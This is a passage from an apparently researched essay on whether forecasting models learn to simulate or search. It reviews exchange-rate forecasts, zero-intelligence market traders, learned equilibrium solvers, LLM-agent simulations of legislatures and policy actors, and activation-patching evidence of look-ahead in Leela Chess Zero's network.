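Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 for the dollar against the German mark, the Japanese yen, the British pound and an average of major currencies. Starting in November 1976, they forecast exchange rates up to a year ahead, re-estimating the models every month with the new data. The structural models had a large advantage because they received the actual money supplies, incomes and interest rates for the date being forecast, even when that date was a year ahead.

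In the main comparison, no structural model had a lower root mean square error than the random walk for any currency at any horizon. (This error is the square root of the average squared miss, here roughly in per cent.) The next table comes from a variant in which Meese and Rogoff replaced money supplies with price levels. Its structural column gives the best of the three models in each case.

| Exchange rate | Random walk, 1 month | Best structural, 1 month | Random walk, 12 months | Best structural, 12 months |
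|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Average of currencies | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

A few other variants beat the random walk in some cases, one by 2% for the currency average at twelve months, but none did so consistently. In a follow-up, *Was it Real?*, the same economists found that the structural models did somewhat less badly in the early Reagan years.

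The random walk was a poor forecast, missing the yen by 18% a year ahead. Meese and Rogoff showed only that the theories of the time couldn't do better. Those theories didn't simulate currency traders but summarized the behaviour of whole economies in a few coefficients, which Meese and Rogoff had to estimate from a few years of data. The result is therefore weak evidence against modelling participants in detail, but good evidence that a plausible theory of a market can forecast worse than the current price alone.

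Moosa and Burns (2015), in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, argue that the random walk is unbeatable only if accuracy is measured solely by the size of the errors. A company that trades currencies may care more about whether the rate will rise or fall, which the random walk doesn't predict. But a trained predictor learns whatever its loss rewards. Suppose a model can predict whether the dollar will rise with 55% accuracy by simulating traders. If it assigns 55% probability to the direction it favours, its expected log loss is 0.993 bits, compared with one bit for a coin toss. An edge that could be very profitable for a trader may therefore provide only a weak training signal.

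### Equilibrium without the path

A forecaster who has no price to copy can sometimes calculate one from an equilibrium condition, a requirement that the final result must meet. Suppose four buyers each want one unit of a good and value it at £10, £8, £6 and £4, while four sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of £3, £5, £7 and £9. At any price between £6 and £7, two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade. At higher prices there are more willing sellers than buyers, and at lower prices there are more willing buyers than sellers. The forecast is therefore two sales at prices between £6 and £7, regardless of the offers and counter-offers that precede them.

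Economists have often tested such forecasts in the laboratory. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes a 1989 market with six buyers and six sellers, most of them business students. Each trader saw only their own values or costs. Supply and demand met at $82–86, and prices soon settled in the low eighties, although none of the traders could have calculated that range.

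The calculation takes little compute, but it needs everyone's values and costs, which no trader knows. It also assumes that the market reaches equilibrium. Real markets rarely work like the textbook account, in which an auctioneer calls out prices and adjusts them until supply matches demand. Even in simple economies, this procedure can fail to reach equilibrium, as Sunder notes the economist Herbert Scarf proved in 1960.

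A model that forecasts a market without modelling its participants' choices might still search internally. For example, it could find the equilibrium by trying out prices until supply equals demand. The options in that search are prices for the whole market and the criterion is that supply matches demand, and no trader in the market has those options or that criterion.

### Traders who choose at random

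Students in Sunder's course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University wrote trading programs to compete with one another, and they asked him to enter one too. He and Dan Gode wrote a single line of code. On a seller's turn, the program asked a random price between the seller's cost and $200, and on a buyer's turn it bid a random price between zero and the buyer's value. It never made a loss, but it had no memory, did not learn and was not designed to maximize profit. When twelve copies traded among themselves, prices varied more than in the human market but still came close to the equilibrium, which surprised Sunder and Gode so much that they spent months looking for a bug.

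Gode and Sunder (1993) reported the experiments in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. They measured allocative efficiency, the share of all possible gains from trade that a market achieves. In the example with four buyers and four sellers, the two best trades produce a total gain of £10. If a unit goes to the buyer who values it at £6 instead of the buyer who values it at £8, the total gain falls to £8, and efficiency is 80%.

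According to Ladley's review *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012), Gode and Sunder compared three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand. Markets of graduate business students and markets of random traders who couldn't make a loss both reached about 99% efficiency. Random traders without that constraint reached about 90% at best, and their prices did not converge. So the ban on losses and the rules of the auction together produced most of the results that economists had credited to the traders' intelligence.

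A simple case shows how auction rules can do this. One seller has a unit that costs nothing to supply and sells it to the highest bidder. One buyer values it at £1, and a great many others value it at v pounds, where v is less than 1. All of them bid at random up to their own value. With so many rivals, the highest of their bids will be almost exactly v, so a rival wins whenever the first buyer bids less than v, which happens with probability v. Each time, the market loses 1 − v of the possible gain. The expected loss is

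v(1 − v),

which is never more than a quarter. If the rivals value the good at very little, they almost never win. If they value it at nearly £1, they often win, but it hardly matters. This agrees with the minimum of 75% that Sunder gives for markets where bids are binding and the highest bid has priority. Letting sellers name prices as well raises the minimum to 81%, and most markets do much better than the minimum.

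Random traders don't reproduce everything about a market. Ladley reports that profits in the human markets tended to move closer to their equilibrium levels from one day to the next, presumably because people learn, while the random traders' profits did not. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten raised a more serious objection in 1997, when they found that random traders match human prices only if supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. They gave each trader a profit margin that it adjusted after every offer or sale, and the resulting markets behaved like human ones in a wider range of conditions. A little modelling of the participants therefore improves the forecast when supply and demand are lopsided, although a simple rule for adjusting margins is not a search.

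Othman (2008) extended the approach to prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Random traders with widely scattered beliefs produced prices that matched findings from real prediction markets. Othman used this result to argue against theories that attribute these markets' accuracy to expert, rational traders. If he is right, a price can be informative because it averages many opinions, even when few of the traders have reasoned about the event.

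### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

Real stock markets can also show regularities that come from their rules. On most modern exchanges, patient traders place limit orders, which set the worst price the trader will accept and wait in a queue called the order book. Impatient traders place market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available. The spread is the gap between the lowest sell offer and the highest buy offer.

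Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, tested a model in which all these orders arrive at random. It predicts the average spread from four quantities:

- μ, the rate at which market orders arrive, in shares;
- α, the rate at which limit orders arrive, in shares per unit of price;
- δ, the rate at which traders cancel limit orders;
- σ, the average size of an order.

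The prediction is

average spread = (μ/α) × [0.28 + 1.86 (σδ/μ)^(3/4)]

If limit orders arrive twice as fast and nothing else changes, the predicted spread halves, because the book fills faster than market orders can empty it.

Farmer and colleagues compared the model with records of 11 stocks on the London Stock Exchange over 21 months, covering about six million orders and cancellations. The model explained 96% of the differences between stocks in the average spread and 76% of the differences in how fast prices wandered. They could adjust only the range of prices over which they counted orders, and they say they chose it more or less arbitrarily.

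These numbers don't show that the model can forecast a stock's spread for next month, because Farmer and colleagues measured the flow of orders over the same months as the spreads. A forecaster would first have to predict that flow, which depends on the traders' choices. Farmer and colleagues compare their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas at one moment without predicting any of them. They call explaining the order flow the harder half of the problem, and they consider intelligent traders essential for explaining the level of prices. Their model also makes prices reverse direction too often, which would give real traders an easy profit.

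Later tests found more gaps. *An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (2007) concludes that its model captures how the spread changes with the flow of orders, but not the spread's absolute size or distribution. Šmíd (2013), in *Zero Intelligence Models of the Continuous Double Auction*, reviewed a large class of such models and found that all failed to describe the order book near the best selling price. Researchers have responded with what *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) calls "low intelligence models", which fit the statistics of order placement to data but still leave out strategy.

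If a trained predictor learned the formula for the spread, it would have a heuristic that takes less computation than a simulation. The busiest of the London stocks averaged more than 2,100 orders and cancellations a day, and each one changed the book that the next trader saw. A network with a hundred layers couldn't replay that sequence in one forward pass, but it could easily calculate an average spread from a few rates. However, economists wrote all these market models by hand, so the results show how much accuracy is possible without search, but not what a network trained on prices or orders would compute.

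### When policy changes

Meese and Rogoff suggested that changes in economic policy during the 1970s might have contributed to the failure of their structural models. The economist Robert Lucas had given a general reason to expect such failures in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. An equation fitted to past data partly reflects how people made decisions under the policies of the time. When a policy changes, people's best decisions change too, and the equation may stop working.

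The standard example is inflation. In older data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might have concluded that it could keep unemployment down by accepting higher prices. But once workers and companies expect inflation, they allow for it when they set wages and prices, and the effect on unemployment disappears. A forecaster who knew only the old relationship would wrongly predict that unemployment would stay low. Asking what companies were trying to achieve would give them a better chance of getting it right.

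The purchasing manager who renews with the current supplier nine times in ten is a smaller example. Suppose the current supplier is foreign and the government puts a 20% tariff on imports. The heuristic based on past renewals still gives a 90% chance of renewal. A simulation of the manager's search adds the tariff to each foreign supplier's price and finds the cheapest supplier that can deliver on time, which may not be the current one. It can do this before anyone has seen the manager react to a tariff.

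Training favours the simulated search more strongly when such changes are more common in the training data. If the search reduces log loss by half a bit on each question that follows a change, but only one question in a hundred follows a change, the average reduction is 0.005 bits. A data set that covers many countries and decades would contain more changes that call for new rules, which corresponds to a larger N in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model.

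A predictor may be able to avoid modelling participants' choices by using recent prices. When a central bank announces a new policy, traders reconsider and prices move within minutes, so a predictor that sees the latest price can use the result of their reasoning without reproducing it. There is usually no such price for a hypothetical question, such as what would happen to the exchange rate if the bank doubled interest rates. A model of the participants is probably most useful for these questions, but a predictor trained only on events that took place is never scored on them.

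Forecasting the effects of a change in market rules doesn't always require a model of the participants' choices either. In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, but experiments with people found several. Ladley describes a 2004 study in which Gode and Sunder reproduced five of seven such effects with random traders. The people in the experiments seem not to have adjusted their strategies enough in response to the ceiling, so a model with no strategy did well. When the experimenters introduced the ceiling after the market had settled, it had no effect on prices, because the traders had already learned what to expect.

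### Hard equilibria and learned solvers

Finding an equilibrium is easy with four buyers and four sellers, but it can be very hard in general. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, if players may choose among their options at random. Computer scientists have proved that finding one is PPAD-hard, even with two players. Finding a competitive equilibrium, in which supply equals demand for every good, is also PPAD-hard under some standard assumptions about what buyers want.

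PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Such a problem can be pictured as a huge number of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. A point with an arrow out but none in starts a path, which must end somewhere because the number of points is finite. The task is to find an end. Following the arrows will work eventually, but the path can be exponentially long compared with the description of the problem. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. No fast method is known for any PPAD-hard problem.

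Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case, and many games are much easier. Traders and their computers have limited time too, so if an equilibrium is too hard for anyone to find, the market probably won't reach it and the equilibrium would be the wrong forecast. A predictor only needs to predict where trading actually leads, and Gode and Sunder's experiments suggest that very simple trading can get close to equilibrium when the market's rules are good.

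Neural networks can also learn to map a game directly to an approximate equilibrium. *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (Marris, Gemp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Neural Equilibrium Solver, a network that mostly computes correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends a move to each player and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. These are easier to find than Nash equilibria. Training used randomly generated games and needed no correct answers, because the loss measured how far the network's output was from meeting the equilibrium conditions.

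A conventional solver, which improves its answer step by step, took about 0.05 seconds per game. The network solved 4,096 games in 0.0025 seconds. In two-player games with eight options per player, the players could gain a total of 0.016 by deviating from the network's solution, compared with 1.00 by deviating from random choices. Payoffs in these games typically vary by about 1. Most of the optimization had taken place during training, as Hubinger and colleagues expected for models that need far less compute to run than to train.

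The network was less reliable on games of other sizes. After training on games with eight options, it did worse than random play on games with four, where possible gains were 4.44 for the network and 1.10 for random play. On larger games it always found an equilibrium, but often not the one it was meant to select. This suggests that training had tuned it to one size of game rather than producing a general solver. Marris and colleagues measured its accuracy but did not examine its inner workings, so some layers might still carry out a few steps of an iterative method.

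They also cite a proof that approximate Nash equilibria are "agnostic PAC learnable", where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Roughly, this means that with enough sample games, a learner can very probably choose a network almost as good as the best one in the available family. The proof doesn't guarantee that the best network is accurate or that gradient descent will find it, so it doesn't conflict with PPAD-hardness.

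An alternative is to build the solver into the network. *Learn to Predict Equilibria via Fixed Point Networks* (Heaton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) does this for problems such as traffic, where each driver's best route depends on what the other drivers do. Suppose 1,500 drivers can choose between two roads. The first takes 10 minutes and the second takes 15, plus one minute for every 100 cars on that road. If 1,000 drivers take the first road and 500 the second, both take 20 minutes and nobody gains by switching.

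Heaton and colleagues' network takes in conditions such as the weather and starts with a guess at the traffic on every road. It then uses a learned function to adjust the guess repeatedly until it stops changing. Heaton and colleagues tested the network on five real road networks, the largest with 914 stretches of road. On average, it got the traffic right to within about 0.5% on 94–98% of the roads. However, they checked it against equilibria they had calculated from travel-time formulas, not against counts of real cars. Real drivers often miss the fastest route, as the GPS data from Minneapolis–St. Paul showed.

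This network comes closer to an internal search than the Neural Equilibrium Solver does, because it repeatedly revises a candidate answer until the answer meets a condition. But its designers supplied the loop, and training only set the rule for revising the answer. The loop also might not be needed. As a step in proving that their design can represent the equilibria, Heaton and colleagues show that an ordinary network without the loop can approximate them to any desired accuracy. The proof relies on restrictive assumptions, including that there is only one equilibrium and that it shifts gradually as conditions change. It also puts no limit on how large the ordinary network might have to be.

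A network can also have a built-in solver without having learned what the participants want. Heaton and colleagues point out that theirs learns where the traffic settles but gives little information about the drivers' costs. A city could use it to find ways to discourage drivers from taking a particular road, but not to work out which changes would leave drivers better off.

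## Do forecasts of institutions and groups improve when their members are simulated?

Market forecasters can often rely on a price or on the balance between supply and demand. A parliament has neither, but its members have party loyalties and voting records, so a forecaster can try to simulate them one by one. Researchers now simulate such actors by giving language models roles, such as a senator or a chipmaker, and asking what each would do. If this makes forecasts more accurate, a predictor can benefit from simulating choices. The experiments compare forecasting methods and do not examine a trained network's internal computation, so a model that answers directly might still simulate the actors internally.

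### One prompt or many actors

The most direct comparison is in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026). They built PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, and asked language models whom each policy would affect and whether it would benefit or harm them. One test covered 153 policies from 2024 or later and 34 roles, such as chipmakers and frontier AI labs. In the joint method, a single prompt asked about all the roles. In the separate method, each role had its own agent, which answered without seeing the others' answers. In a third method, the agents then read one another's answers and could revise their own once.

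Le and colleagues scored the predictions of benefit and harm by macro-F1. The F1 score for harm combines the share of predicted harms that were correct with the share of actual harms the model found, and it is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 averages the scores for harm and benefit, so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. In another PolicyCast test, always giving the more common answer was right 62% of the time but had a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

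A joint prompt that showed the model every role at once beat separate agents by 0.07 to 0.12 macro-F1 with all three models tested (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B). The joint prompt was also better at identifying which roles a policy would affect. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02. Le and colleagues think that the joint prompt lets a model compare the roles, and that reading the other answers afterwards doesn't make up for missing that comparison.

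Precedents were more useful than descriptions of the actors. Adding 16 earlier examples with their answers raised macro-F1 in eight of nine combinations of model and method. Adding detailed profiles of the actors' activities and interests lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.61 to 0.45, and adding precedents to the profiles raised it to 0.72. Training on past cases helped most. On a separate test with 12 broad categories, a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters scored 0.85, at least 0.17 higher than DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which are much larger but were not trained on past cases.

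Conversation between agents did little to improve accuracy. Over 20 rounds on 20 policies, targeted messages lowered Qwen2.5-72B's macro-F1 by 0.09, while debate left it unchanged because the agents rarely revised anything. In another experiment, Le and colleagues reran 121 cases in which one agent had accepted another's proposal. The agent took the proposed action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% with the full pitch, and 40.5% when the prompt merely named the action as an option. These agents seem to have depended on being given options, whereas a real chipmaker would have to think of its own. This kind of role-play may therefore imitate an actor's search poorly.

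The reference answers are a weak point. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted the benefits and harms for the 34 roles from published analyses, so a high score means agreement with its version of what the analysts wrote, not with measured effects. This may favor the joint prompt, because an analyst also surveys all the affected groups at once. Some models' training data may also have included what happened after a policy's date, although the joint prompt had the same advantage with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021.

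PolicyCast also includes 99 bills with official outcomes. A multi-agent method scored highest on these, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on bills that passed and bills that failed) of 0.96. A rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, and a prompt with the bill's text scored 0.80. But 64% of the bills came before the training of the models used in the multi-agent method, so those models may have memorized some results.

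### A legislature where simulation helped

The clearest success for simulated actors comes from Li, Gong and Jiang (2024), who predicted in *Political Actor Agent* how 432 members of the US House of Representatives would vote on bills. Each member's agent received a profile with personal details, facts about the district, bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. It considered each bill in light of its own judgment, its constituents' wishes and its party leaders' position. Agents for the leaders, the relevant committee chair and members of groups interested in the bill voted first, and the other agents saw those votes before choosing.

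With GPT-4o mini playing the members, the method predicted 91.8% of votes correctly, compared with 86.5% for the best of five conventional models trained on the earliest 20% of the voting data. When the conventional models trained on 60% of the data, the simulation's lead shrank to 0.4 percentage points (92.1% against 91.7%). With Llama-3-70B, the simulation was less accurate than the best conventional model at every amount of training data, though it scored higher on macro-F1.

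These comparisons mix the benefit of simulation with the benefit of using a large language model. Li and colleagues partly separated the two by removing parts of the method. Without the step in which leaders vote first, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 80.7%, and without the three points of view it fell to 80.1%. Both steps seem to help, but Li and colleagues did not test using one prompt to predict all the votes together, which was the stronger method in PolicyCast.

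Memory is another possible explanation, since a language model may have read about the votes. Replacing members' names and bill numbers with random numbers lowered accuracy by only one point, to 90.8%. Swapping the names of members with different views lowered it to 90.1%. Recall of named politicians therefore explains little of the result, although a model could still recognise a bill from its text. The profiles also drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, which may describe events after some of the votes.

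Many simulations of institutions are never tested this way. *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024) describes agents that play members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and its evidence is that experts found their discussions believable. Agents can debate believably and still vote differently from the real senators. Le and colleagues cite a review in which 15 of 35 studies of this general kind relied only on subjective judgments of plausibility.

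### What the other players' choices are worth

Simulating other people can improve a forecast by at most as much as perfect knowledge of their choices would. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both the gain from simulation and this upper limit in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. They used two data sets. One contains human games of Diplomacy, in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets and then reveal them together. The other contains trades on Polymarket, where people bet on future events.

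The mathematics is a weighted average. If H is the history, a is one player's own action and b is a possible combination of everyone else's actions, then

P(outcome | H, a) = Σ P(b | H, a) × P(outcome | H, a, b),

where the sum runs over every possible b. The first factor predicts the other people and the second predicts what follows from their choices. Ni and colleagues tested models that knew only one player's action, models that also had to predict the others' behaviour, and models that received the others' recorded actions. For Diplomacy, the scores below are the percentage of next board positions that a model predicted exactly. For Polymarket, they are the percentage of hours in which it correctly predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same.

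| Model and data | One player's action only | Also predicts the others | Given the others' actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (fine-tuned), Diplomacy | 20.8 | 22.9 | 65.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol, Diplomacy | 7.5 | 11.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (fine-tuned), Polymarket | 59.9 | 60.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol, Polymarket | 48.5 | 52.6 | 54.6 |

In Diplomacy, the fine-tuned model would gain 44 percentage points from knowing the other players' orders, but it gained only two from trying to predict them. Larger models and longer histories didn't close the gap. In the phases with the most interaction, no model did better than a rule that carried out the player's own orders and assumed everyone else did nothing. The possible gain was smaller on Polymarket, but GPT-6-Sol achieved about two-thirds of it.

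So a task can depend heavily on other people's choices and still create little selection pressure toward simulating them. When six opponents choose in secret and try to outguess one another, a model may be able to capture very little of the potential gain.

Another drawback of simulating events step by step is that each step builds on earlier mistakes. When forecasting Polymarket prices 24 hours ahead, the fine-tuned models were two to four points more accurate if they predicted the result directly than if they predicted one hour at a time. This was true even though the hourly method received the recorded trading activity as it went along. The GPT-6 models, which had no training on the task, did better with the hourly method.

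### From individuals to the group

People can also be hard to predict individually but easy to predict as a group, or the reverse. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with groups of 32 language-model agents. Each agent had its own background and had friendly or unfriendly ties to some of the others. The agents considered either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement, then exchanged short messages and revised their opinions for eight rounds.

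El and colleagues then tried to predict the agents with a formula from the physics of magnets. Write an opinion as +1 or −1. Let F be the sum of the opinions of an agent's friendly neighbours, U the sum for its unfriendly neighbours, and g the agent's own leaning on the question. In a slightly simplified notation, the probability that the agent's next opinion is +1 is

P(+1) = σ(aF + bU + g), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

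The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The weights a and b measure the influence of friends and opponents, and come from fitting the formula to past rounds. Suppose a is 0.5, b is −0.2 and the agent has no leaning. If three friends hold +1, one friend holds −1 and one opponent holds +1, then F is 2, U is 1 and the total is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69.

Most agents keep their opinion in most rounds, so El and colleagues weighted changes and non-changes of opinion equally, which means that always predicting no change scores 50%. The formula scored 75–86% when it predicted one round ahead on new questions, and 61–77% when it predicted all later rounds from the initial opinions alone. It also predicted the shares of different group outcomes, such as persistent splits and reversed majorities, with an average error of about three percentage points for mathematics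 and five for politics. However, it exaggerated how often individual agents switched back and forth.

The agents in this experiment wrote out reasons for their opinions, but the formula did not use those reasons. It predicted much of what the 32 language models did from a weighted count of neighbours. It is a learned heuristic, like the purchasing manager's "renews nine times in ten". It predicts the behaviour of language-model agents, though, and people may respond differently.

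*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these group histories to test whether better predictions of individuals give better predictions of groups. The simplest comparison was between formulas that used the group's average opinion and formulas that also used each agent's neighbours and their opinions. Neighbours' opinions improved individual predictions in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test. On new questions, they reduced log loss by about 0.22 bits per update. They also reduced the error in the predicted group average, but only by 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1.

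Adding an agent's past opinions and those of its neighbours improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 combinations but had no clear effect on the group forecast. In one combination, which Itkin chose because it showed a reversal, adding neighbours' opinions improved individual predictions but increased the group error from 0.42 to 0.53. A formula that ignored interaction had a group error of 0.17.

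Forecasts of individual members can improve while the forecast of the group gets worse. Suppose half of a group's members say yes with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, so that 50% say yes on average. A forecaster who gives everyone a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of one bit per person but predicts the group average exactly. Another forecaster, who gives the two halves 0.95 and 0.25, has a lower loss of 0.54 bits per person but predicts that 60% of the group will say yes. The second forecaster's group forecast is worse because it overestimates both halves, while the first forecaster's errors cancel out.

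Feedback makes the problem worse in a full simulation, where the formula receives its own predictions instead of the true opinions it receives in a one-round test. A small bias toward yes can then spread from neighbour to neighbour. Itkin gives a bound on the resulting group error, but it is loose. For 32 agents over eight rounds, the bound does not rule out any level of error, even when the average excess loss is only 0.014 bits per update.

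In a later experiment with 24 new statements, Itkin used the formulas to predict three rounds from the three before them. For agents based on one Qwen model, a rule with two numbers (the chance that a yes stays yes and the chance that a no becomes yes) had less than a tenth of the squared error of a formula that used the network of neighbours. For agents based on a Gemma model, neither method was reliably better.

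*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) used language models as the participants in nine published experiments on business decisions. The simulated participants often reproduced the main effect, such as auction sellers setting a higher minimum price when there were more bidders. But the spread of their answers often differed from the spread of people's answers, even with strong models. Simulated participants may therefore predict which way an average will move but give poor probabilities for what one person will do. The findings were already public, so the models may have recalled some of them.

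### Forecasting worlds full of players

Real institutions produce each outcome once, which makes it hard to tell a bad forecast from bad luck. Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight, can be replayed from the same point many times. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) used it to create forecasting questions. A language model read a report on a game at turn 60 and predicted later events, such as whether a civilization would have more than 25 cities by turn 240. Nine selected models averaged Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. They made almost no mistakes when asked about the report itself, so their forecasting errors did not come mainly from misreading it.

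In a later, larger version, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each of eight games 1,000 times to estimate the true probability of each event. They tested 24 models on 750 Freeciv questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. The score was the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, so lower is better. The best model averaged 0.103, which was worse than the 0.074 averaged by a base rate calculated from how similar questions turned out in the other games. More capable models were only slightly better than less capable ones.

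The models did better in Micropolis, a city simulator that ran without any players. On questions with probabilities in the same range, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate, and more capable models were clearly more accurate. The two simulators also differ in their rules, time spans and selection of questions, so the comparison doesn't establish that the players made Freeciv harder to forecast. Freeciv's players also follow fixed programmed rules, so they are not much like human rivals.

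The result is weak evidence about simulation, because Lee and colleagues did not compare direct forecasts with simulated players. They used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could choose one, which left the models little room to work through the players' options. The models also saw a report instead of the full state of the game, and did not see the results from other games that were used to calculate the base rate. Precedents like these were also more useful than actor profiles in PolicyCast.

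The third simulator, Starsim, follows an epidemic through 5,000 simulated people. Lee and colleagues compared the language models with a standard set of equations that tracks only the total numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. Using only the information in the report, the equations beat 17 of the 24 language models. The most useful model of a group may therefore be one that tracks its totals rather than its individual members.

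### When simulation is worth the effort

Simulating a group's members is most likely to improve a forecast when only a few people decide the result. If a forecast depends on predicting every actor's choice correctly, and each prediction independently has a 90% chance of being right, the forecast has an 81% chance of success with two actors, 53% with six and less than 3% with 34. The House of Representatives has hundreds of members, but predicting its leaders first apparently made the others easier to predict. Even a few actors can be hard to predict, as in the game Diplomacy, where players write their orders in secret.

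Simulation also has a larger advantage when precedents are scarce. In the House study, simulation's lead over conventional models fell from 5.3 points to 0.4 as those models had more votes to learn from. But the forecaster still has to know something useful about the actors. In PolicyCast, the detailed profiles made DeepSeek-V3's forecasts worse even though it had no precedents.

New rules are a third case, at least in theory, for the reason given in the Lucas critique. None of these studies compares direct forecasting with simulated actors before and after a change of rules. The closest test is in Diplomacy, where Ni and colleagues changed one player's orders and had models predict the result. When the change didn't affect the next board, fine-tuned models that weren't given the other players' orders still predicted a difference more than half the time. Giving them those orders reduced the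 rate to about 30%. A model may predict different moves by the opponents each time it evaluates an option, and then attribute the resulting difference to the option.

A model trained on many resolved events will have precedents for most ordinary questions. If these results carry over to what networks learn internally, simulating people would help mainly on unusual questions with a few identifiable decision-makers, and only if the model can predict those people well.

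## Does a network trained to predict a search engine learn to look ahead?

Research on chess has looked inside the trained network, which the experiments with simulated legislators and chipmakers did not do. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, contains a network that learns to predict the result of a tree search, so studying it directly tests whether learning to predict a search makes a network search internally. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network would need something like a tree search to play chess well on its own, whereas Vendrov expected that AlphaZero's move-choosing network did not search.

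### What Leela's network predicts

Leela combines its network with a hand-written tree search. The search starts from the current position and explores moves, then replies to those moves, and so on, producing a tree of positions. The tree is far too large to examine in full, so the network guides the search with two main outputs, called heads. The policy head gives a probability to every legal move, and the value head estimates how likely the player to move is to win, draw or lose.

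The search proceeds in visits. Each visit starts at the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its averages for all the moves on the way there. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for choosing which move to follow. At each position, it is the one with the highest value of

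Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where

- Q is the average value found so far below the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win;
- P is the policy head's probability for the move;
- n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the number of visits to all moves from that position;
- c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. The move with the highest probability from the policy head has P = 0.6, but its Q is only 0.1 after 70 visits, so its score is 0.27. Another move has P = 0.1 and Q = 0.5 after only four visits, so its score is 0.90 and the search follows it next. If its Q stays high, it will get most of the later visits.

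The visit counts thus summarize the result of the search. If a move receives 720 of 800 visits, the policy head's training target for that move is 90%. So the policy head learns to predict a search, while the value head learns to predict the result of the game. Leela plays the training games against itself using this search.

Both heads must produce their outputs in a single forward pass. The network that most of these studies examine has 15 layers and about 100 million parameters, so it can't replay hundreds of visits one after another. Any search inside it would have to be much smaller or run mostly in parallel. The policy head still plays well without the hand-written search. A program that used only the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, well below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

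Leela's design also makes its computation easier to study. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, as Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chessformer*, which uses the same design to predict human moves. The policy head scores each move from the numbers for its starting and landing squares. Researchers can therefore change the numbers for one square and see how the network's choice of move changes.

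### Evidence of look-ahead

The first evidence of look-ahead in Leela came from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They did not expect the network to look ahead in every position, so they searched for positions where it would be most useful. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They kept a puzzle only if

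- a much weaker Leela network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less;
- the full network gave each of those moves at least 50%;
- the weak network gave the opponent's best reply at least 50%, which means that the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the total. Sacrifices are common among them. In 83%, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually capturing the piece that just moved there. These studies count each player's moves separately, so the "third move" is the player's second.

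In one experiment, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal numbers with numbers from a different input. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that ruined the solution, such as adding a pawn. They chose changes that strongly affected the full network but hardly affected the weak one, so that simple heuristics would probably miss them. They then ran the full network on the original board, but at one layer they replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the altered board. If this lowers the probability of the right move, that square held information the network was using.

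The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Swapping that square's numbers in the middle of the network had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the 61 squares outside the line and the altered part of the board, the average effect was equivalent to lowering it from 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found how some of this information reaches the first move. A transformer moves information between squares through components called attention heads. In one late-layer head, L12H12, a single connection carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero reduced the probability of the right move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18% or more. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together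 had a much smaller effect.

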